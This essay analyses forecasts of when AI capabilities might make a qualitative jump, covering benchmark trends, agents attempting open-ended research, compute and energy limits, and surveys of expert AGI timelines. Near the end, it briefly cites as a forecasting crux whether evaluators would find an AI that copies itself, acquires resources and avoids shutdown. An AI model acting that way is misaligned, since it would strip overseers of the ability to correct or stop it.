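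François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, has changed his forecast the most. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. He had defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently someone picks up new skills, and designed puzzles that people find easy but a model can't solve from memory. The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Leading models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model, so a weakness that looked fundamental in the spring was gone by the autumn. However, developers may have trained their models on similar games, and Chollet has never treated passing one version of the test as proof of AGI.

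Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the version of the argument that has held up best. In June 2025 he argued that models lack the ability to learn on the job. An employee becomes valuable over months by absorbing feedback and noticing small failures, whereas a model starts every session from the same state. Developers let agents keep written notes, but Patel thinks notes are a poor substitute for practice, just as reading a previous student's notes doesn't teach someone to play an instrument. He also points out that AI companies pay experts to build training exercises for one piece of office software after another, which would be unnecessary if models learned as people do.

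Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032, so he is sceptical of a jump in the next five years but not clearly of one in the next ten. At the time, he thought the breakthrough would bring a sudden leap, because thousands of copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job. By December 2025 he expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive gradually, like most other abilities. His first view shows why a missing ability is an awkward argument against a jump by 2036, since progress may be slower until somebody develops that ability but perhaps surge afterwards.

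Optimists can reply that models keep improving without the ability to learn from colleagues. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. By that standard he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and he finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. But his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. An inability to learn from colleagues would do the most damage in these areas.

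### Training on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning depends on grades that are reliable and easy to produce, so sceptics infer that progress will stay concentrated in programming and mathematics. If they are right, and running a research project also takes judgement, the time-horizon trend is weak evidence about when AI will be able to run one.

METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people.

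The same results offer optimists some encouragement. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Judgement therefore seems to be improving too, although a design can apparently pass the bar narrowly and still be of no use to the people who asked for it. Two verbal ratings a year apart are too few to show how fast it is improving. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

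A second source of evidence is the data OpenAI published in November on the research tasks its employees hand to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

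That pattern doesn't fit the sceptics' explanation very well. Inference code is easy to check in principle, since a computer can test whether the output is right and measure how fast the code runs. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems closer to judgement. So the difference between checkable tasks and judgement tasks can only partly explain where models do badly. They may also do badly when an agent has to know a lot about a company's large and unusual codebase.

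Naam used the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to estimate time horizons for real work at an 80% success rate. For the same models, his projections from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the best AI available on 1 September, the benchmark projection was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about nine minutes).

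A gap of a fixed size would only delay the progress that optimists forecast. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay it by about 18 months and a 133-fold gap by about 25 months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continued, the delay would keep growing and forecasters could learn very little about real work from the benchmark trend. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

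One objection Naam answers is that some of the tasks were impossible, which could have made the measured 80% horizon much shorter. Suppose an agent can't do 15% of the assigned tasks, however short they are, for instance because it lacks access to a file or nobody explained what they wanted. To complete 80% of all the tasks, it must complete 94% of the possible ones. On a success curve like METR's, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, although the model is no worse. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

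The 46% figure suggests something of this kind. An agent that completes nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a couple of hours. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would make it about half an hour, but Naam's estimate is 12 minutes. Much of the failure on real work probably has little to do with task length. The cause doesn't matter to someone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it, but it matters to a forecaster because a company can fix missing access and vague instructions without waiting for a better model.

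Optimists also expect developers to find ways of grading judgement. The obvious way is to have an AI do the grading, and an experiment on AI research in summer 2026 produced mixed evidence on whether that would work.

### Whether models originate ideas

Some sceptics argue that because models learn from what people have already written, models can recombine known ideas very skilfully but will seldom produce an important new one. They conclude that AI research would slow down as soon as it relied on models for its ideas. This is the most direct argument against an intelligence explosion.

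In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then had the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. Ordinary peer review is a much weaker test. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that gets in.

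The team did this for two papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, graphics chips for experiments, and access to the open web.

Both papers were clearly rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the human authors' own but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent on the personas question had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that type could work. One of the human authors called this "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

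Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators what would happen. (One of them skipped some of the questions.)

| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper worth at least a weak acceptance | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Minor findings that interest the original authors | 60% chance (median) | Yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
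| Technical errors that the agent can't get out of | 9 of 11 expected them | No |

The collaborators were right to doubt the agents' research but far too pessimistic about their engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and got stuck only once, because of a fault in the software that ran them. Sceptics' predictions about what AI can't do may therefore be more reliable for some parts of research than for others.

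The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. It also pointed out that failing with six statistics doesn't prove that others would fail. The agents added caveats but kept their designs. Kirgis and colleagues see potential for reinforcement learning, because a reviewer that recognises bad research could grade a model in training. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

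Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are also well-known sceptics. However, the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

Other tests from the autumn point in the same direction. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covered many more cases, giving research agents the background to 152 papers that a leading AI conference had chosen for talks. It compared the agents' decisions with those of the human researchers in 456 runs, and the agents frequently missed the key decisions at several stages of the work. But the test measured resemblance, so an agent that took a different but equally good route would also score badly. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026),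 a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five finished papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show the same weakness in a more everyday setting. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round as 11 tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's charts and asked for a new one, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. All six models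 in the November round fell short of the employee standard too, including, Hong notes, the two with the highest ECI scores.

Optimists can fairly point out that two of these studies compare AI with unusually good human research. Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from high-quality unpublished papers, and the 152 papers were among the best at their conference. Most human researchers given six days and a few thousand dollars wouldn't produce a paper of that quality either. The comparison shows that agents can't yet replace strong researchers working for months, but not that they originate less than an average researcher does in a week. A company that can run thousands of agents at once may also need only a few of them to have a good idea.

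The models in the most careful experiments are also already out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it writes that for now people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

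Mathematics is the best evidence against a strict version of the argument about originality. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, contended that the mathematical results AI companies announced that summer were less novel than they looked, but a model can evidently produce new results when someone else has posed the problem and a computer can check the answer. The studies of AI research raise doubts about whether a model can pick a problem worth solving and tell when an approach has failed. Those tasks require judgement, so the argument about originality now largely overlaps with the argument about checkable tasks, and treating them as separate reasons for doubt would count much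 of the same evidence twice.

### Chips, electricity and money

Even if present methods could produce a jump, developers might run out of the resources to apply them. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three parts. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which multiply to about 11-fold a year. Spending most obviously can't keep growing at this rate, because it would eventually exceed the size of the economy.

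Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The table projects Anthropic's spending at its recent growth rate and at the slower 2.5-fold rate.

| Date | Yearly spending at 4-fold growth | Yearly spending at 2.5-fold growth |
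|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | $160 billion | $100 billion |
| Late 2028 | $640 billion | $250 billion |
| Late 2029 | $2.6 trillion | $630 billion |
| Late 2030 | $10 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

In the middle column, Anthropic's compute bill would be close to the yearly revenue of the world's largest companies by late 2028, and about a twelfth of world output by late 2030. Cost should therefore slow the growth of compute between 2028 and 2031, unless AI brings in enough revenue by then to pay for it, as optimists expect. Whether cost limits AI's progress thus depends partly on how valuable AI has already become.

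Electricity takes longer to secure than funding because grid connections and power stations take years to build. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. It named delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing fourfold every year, while data centres' total electricity use is projected to double in five years. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, but for compute to keep growing at that rate, the largest training runs would also have to take an increasing share of the power.

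Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to work out when AI training will reach these limits. It estimates that by 2030 the power supply would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations and the chip supply would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If training runs grow fourfold a year from there, they would reach the power limit in late 2029 and the chip limit about a year later. These dates could easily be off by a year or two, because the estimates are two years old and have wide ranges.

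Chips are already scarce in one sense, because demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. But supply can rise very fast. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled in three months. Chips are also getting better suited to agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

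Hitting one of these limits would slow progress without stopping it. If spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about 62% of its former pace. The real figure would probably be lower, because finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. Genewein and colleagues think the recent pace could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by then.

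Even if a shortage held back the most advanced AI, less advanced AI could still cross important thresholds as it became cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could afford work in 2036 that only a few companies could attempt in 2026, even if the best AI had not improved. They caution that falling costs may not help with tasks that require the latest model, such as defending computers against attackers who also have it.

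These dates matter more for a ten-year forecast than for a five-year one. If large increases in compute are likely to end around 2030, the yearly chance of a jump that depends on them should be highest over the next four years and fall after that. A forecaster who accepts this shouldn't double the probability of such a jump by 2031 to get the probability by 2036.

### Capability and its effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, with each stage moving at its own pace. Factories had electric motors for many years before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings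 and retrain workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Failures like that give hospitals and regulators good reasons to move slowly, even when a more capable model arrives. On this view, AI could make a large jump on every benchmark in 2029 without much effect on the economy of 2031.

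Most of the essay is therefore about effects, but part of it concerns capability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that performance on these tasks is limited by the world's unpredictability and people's resistance, and that more intelligence wouldn't remove either.

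AI can improve quickly and still have little economic effect if its work usually falls short of what clients require. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out, and that Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Part of the gain came from better agent software. A sixfold rise is very fast progress, but Fable 5's work was still unacceptable on about five of every six projects. Hong and colleagues attribute AI's limited effect on the economy so far to the same problem. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find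 and fix the rest, and an employer gets most of the benefit only when a model meets all of them.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" (roughly, AI that can match people at nearly everything), and would stop being one if that happened soon. They agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be too easy, that models might still regularly fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

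If both sides accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology, they disagree mainly about how likely it is and how soon it could come. Those are questions about capability, so evidence that hospitals or law firms are slow to adopt AI is only indirectly relevant.

Slow adoption in the wider economy is also a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI, because AI companies adopt their own products immediately. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. The companies don't need a regulator's approval, and they can reorganise their work around a new model the week it appears. The research feedback loop could therefore run for years inside a few companies before its effects showed clearly in economic statistics.

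## How far expert forecasts differ, and why

In 2026, well-informed people gave dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread exists because they were forecasting different events, or the same event described in different words, but much of it is real disagreement.

### What researchers, forecasters and company leaders predict

AI Impacts, the group that studied jumps in past technologies, also runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in the group's *FAQ* that she has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted that October, included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, 738 researchers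 together had put the 50% date at 2060.

The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The respondents had answered three months after the first reasoning models appeared, before most of the recent acceleration was visible.

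LEAP is more up to date because its members answer a new set of questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who were chosen because policymakers are likely to consult them. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons, which partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that people who fill in such surveys haven't thought very hard.

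LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

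Company leaders expect human-level AI much sooner. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the heads of the leading laboratories were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His definition of AGI is demanding, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. By that he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking most people can. Outside the companies, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

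| Who | When | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, in nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
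| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

None of these people was asked directly about a qualitative jump. AGI by any of these definitions would be an enormous one, but AI could make a large jump and still fall short of AGI. A forecaster's probability of a jump by 2036 should therefore be higher than their probability of AGI by then, perhaps much higher.

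### How to read LEAP's AGI forecast

In LEAP's results, experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
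| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 assuming linear interpolation between the quartiles. The unconditional median is therefore about seven years later than the headline date.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% and the 25% are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes at all, at 25%, 10% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%. But the experts' own overall probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 15%, 8% and about 48%, with a median of 15%. Avoiding this error requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

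LEAP's quartiles don't give the probability of AGI within five or ten years, so estimating it requires assuming a shape for the probability curve. A lognormal curve, which rises steeply and then has a long tail, fits the three quartiles fairly well. It implies an overall chance of AGI of roughly 4% by late 2031 and 14% by late 2036. These figures are rougher than the 20% for 2039 because they depend on the part of the curve the experts said least about.

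These forecasts are also out of date. The experts answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and before AI began to solve famous mathematical problems. They would probably give earlier dates now, but their past answers suggest the change would be modest. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Over nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

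### Definitions and question wording

Forecasts differ partly because experts define AGI differently. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a much lower bar than Hassabis's version, and neither requires a robot that can do physical work such as fixing a boiler, which a machine that can do "every task" presumably could. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ambiguous definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave a substantial part of it unexplained.

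LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI than the experts in the 2023 survey, though LEAP's definition and timing would both lead one to expect a much earlier date. LEAP's AGI is the easier target in most respects, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after the others, following a great deal of progress. The definition can't explain the later date, which may have more to do with who answered and how each team combined the answers.

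Definition appears to have its largest effect in the 2023 survey, where the forecasts for machines doing every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

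The gap therefore looks like an effect of wording. Respondents may have thought of something like translating a page when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a teacher when they read "occupation", including the parts of the job that nobody writes down. Those asked about occupations had also been asked first to think about particular jobs, including some that would be among the last to be automated. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But groups drawn from the same population differed by 69 years over two descriptions of nearly the same event, so many respondents can't have had a settled forecast before they read the question.

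Subtler changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance by certain years. People asked the second way tend to give later forecasts, although consistent answers to both questions would describe the same curve. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

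Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent supplied only three points, so the analyst has to draw a curve through them and then combine thousands of curves. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance within 20 years and a 35% chance within 40. The researcher's median, the point at which the chance reaches 50%, then depends on which curve the analyst chooses. A bell-shaped curve through the two points puts it 57 years away, and a lognormal curve puts it 72 years away.

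Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that they describe much the same thing. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer account of what the researchers believed in 2023 than 2047 alone, which leaves out their later answer, 2116, to nearly the same question.

### Facts, models of progress and starting assumptions

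Experts would still disagree even with better wording. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

Forecasts differ partly because people know different things. Company leaders, for example, have access to unreleased models. But people can disagree just as much after seeing the same new evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, while Tadepalli read the same assessment and did not expect superintelligence that year.

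Such people usually differ in their model of progress, meaning their view of which developments lead to which others. In LEAP, for example, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from eight hours to a 2,000-hour work-year takes eight more doublings, or less than five years even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Someone who thought software tasks were a good guide to everything else would therefore expect something close to AGI by the mid-2030s. The median expert expects it about 15 years later, so most of the panel must believe either that the software trend will slow down or that other kinds of work won't follow it.

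Forecasters with very different models of AI progress can still agree about the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree much more about what large benchmark gains would lead to than about whether those gains will come. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later, so the year's results did little to show whose model was better.

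Sarma and colleagues sort these disagreements into three questions: whether present methods can reach AGI, how suddenly capability would then increase, and how fast society would change in response. The third has no bearing on whether capability will jump. People discussing "AI timelines" often argue about all three at once, which makes them sound further apart on capability than they are.

Forecasts also differ because experts start from different assumptions, and shared evidence can be slow to bring them together. Suppose a sceptic begins with a 10% chance of a jump by 2036 and an optimist with 50%. Both then see a result that they agree is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, and the optimist's go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50.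 They would need to see several more results like this before their forecasts were close.

### Who is asked, and who has a stake

Every panel reflects how its members were chosen. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading conferences, most of whom study narrow problems and have no special reason to think about 2047. LEAP selects people for their prominence. Neither panel is a random sample of people who understand the question, because nobody has a list of such people.

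Within LEAP, though, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts, the two groups most often cast as opponents in this debate, now largely agree. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in 2025, but by spring 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner.

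Company leaders are the real outliers. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, of which the rapid one came closest to the leaders' claims. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and 28% the slow one, in which progress levels off near where it was in 2025. (The institute first presented the 23% as the probability of the scenario itself, and later corrected this in *Introducing LEAP*.)

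The leaders' optimism may reflect their commercial interest, but selection could produce the same pattern even if they are all sincere, since people who expected AGI in 2100 did not found companies to build it. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell, Legg was already forecasting AGI for around 2028. He could still be wrong, but his forecast isn't a product of DeepMind's present finances.

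A third possibility is that the leaders know more. If inside knowledge were the main cause, their employees would probably share their views, but LEAP's industry members gave much the same forecasts as its economists. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because "industry" is a broad category and Murphy and colleagues collected the answers in 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic had gone very far. Still, it suggests that the leaders' forecasts shouldn't be read as the view of the AI industry. Todd argues that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, so their commercial interest is a reason to check their forecasts rather than ignore them.

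### Uncertainty within and between forecasters

A spread of forecasts can come about in two ways. Each person may be very unsure, or each may be fairly sure of a different answer. Statisticians separate the two by using variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement. If one person expects an event in 2030 and another expects it in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 4 years, the within-person variance is 4², or 16. Their means lie 10 years either side of 2040, so the between-person variance is 10², or 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for 86% of the total variance of 116.

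If the same two people each had a standard deviation of 10 years, both parts of the variance would be 100 and disagreement would account for half. In the first pair, at least one person is badly wrong, because 2050 is five standard deviations from 2030, whereas in the second pair each thinks the other could easily be right. A newspaper would report both pairs as "experts split between 2030 and 2050".

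LEAP's experts are much more like the second pair. Across all the questions that let people express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. A typical expert's own uncertainty is therefore about as large as the disagreement among experts. A chart showing only the spread of experts' central estimates leaves out about half the variance, and the true standard deviation is about 1.4 times the one it shows.

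That split is an average over questions on topics such as electricity use, working hours and benchmark scores, and the split for AGI could be quite different. Experts disagreed very widely on some questions. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. The formula also doesn't work for an AGI date forecast that gives, say, a 20% chance to "never", because such a forecast has no finite mean or variance. It works only for dates conditional on AGI arriving, and so leaves out disagreement about whether AGI will arrive.

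The same approach can separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. Suppose two economists both give rapid AI progress a 50% chance. One expects the economy to grow by 8% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, and the other expects 3% and 2%. Their overall forecasts are 5% and 2.5%, and the gap comes entirely from their different views of how rapid progress would affect growth. Asking each economist for a forecast under each scenario would reveal this. Without such answers, a wide range of economic forecasts is poor evidence that experts disagree about AI capabilities.

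### What happened when forecasters tried to resolve a disagreement

If the disagreement came mostly from misunderstanding, long discussion should reduce it. The institute behind LEAP tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is a different question from whether capability will jump, since someone can expect an enormous jump and think it will be safe. The project is still the most careful study of how people on opposite sides of an argument about AI respond to each other.

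The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they all read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

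The two groups' forecasts hardly changed, with the sceptics' median going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

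The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that, for the median pair, learning the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

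A good crux must meet two conditions, as an invented example shows. An optimist and a sceptic disagree about whether AI capabilities will make a qualitative jump by 2036, and the possible crux is whether, by the end of 2028, AI will run a whole research project without help.

| | Chance that AI runs the project by 2028 | Chance of a jump if it does | Chance of a jump if it doesn't | Chance of a jump today |
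|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 45% | 7.5% | 15% |

They are 45 points apart today, and would be 25 points apart if AI runs the project and 12.5 points apart if it doesn't. The gap narrows either way because both would change their minds and because they expect different answers. If they had both given the project the same chance, widening after one answer would, on average, cancel any narrowing after the other. In 2023 the two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so questions about the 2020s could do little to bring their forecasts closer.

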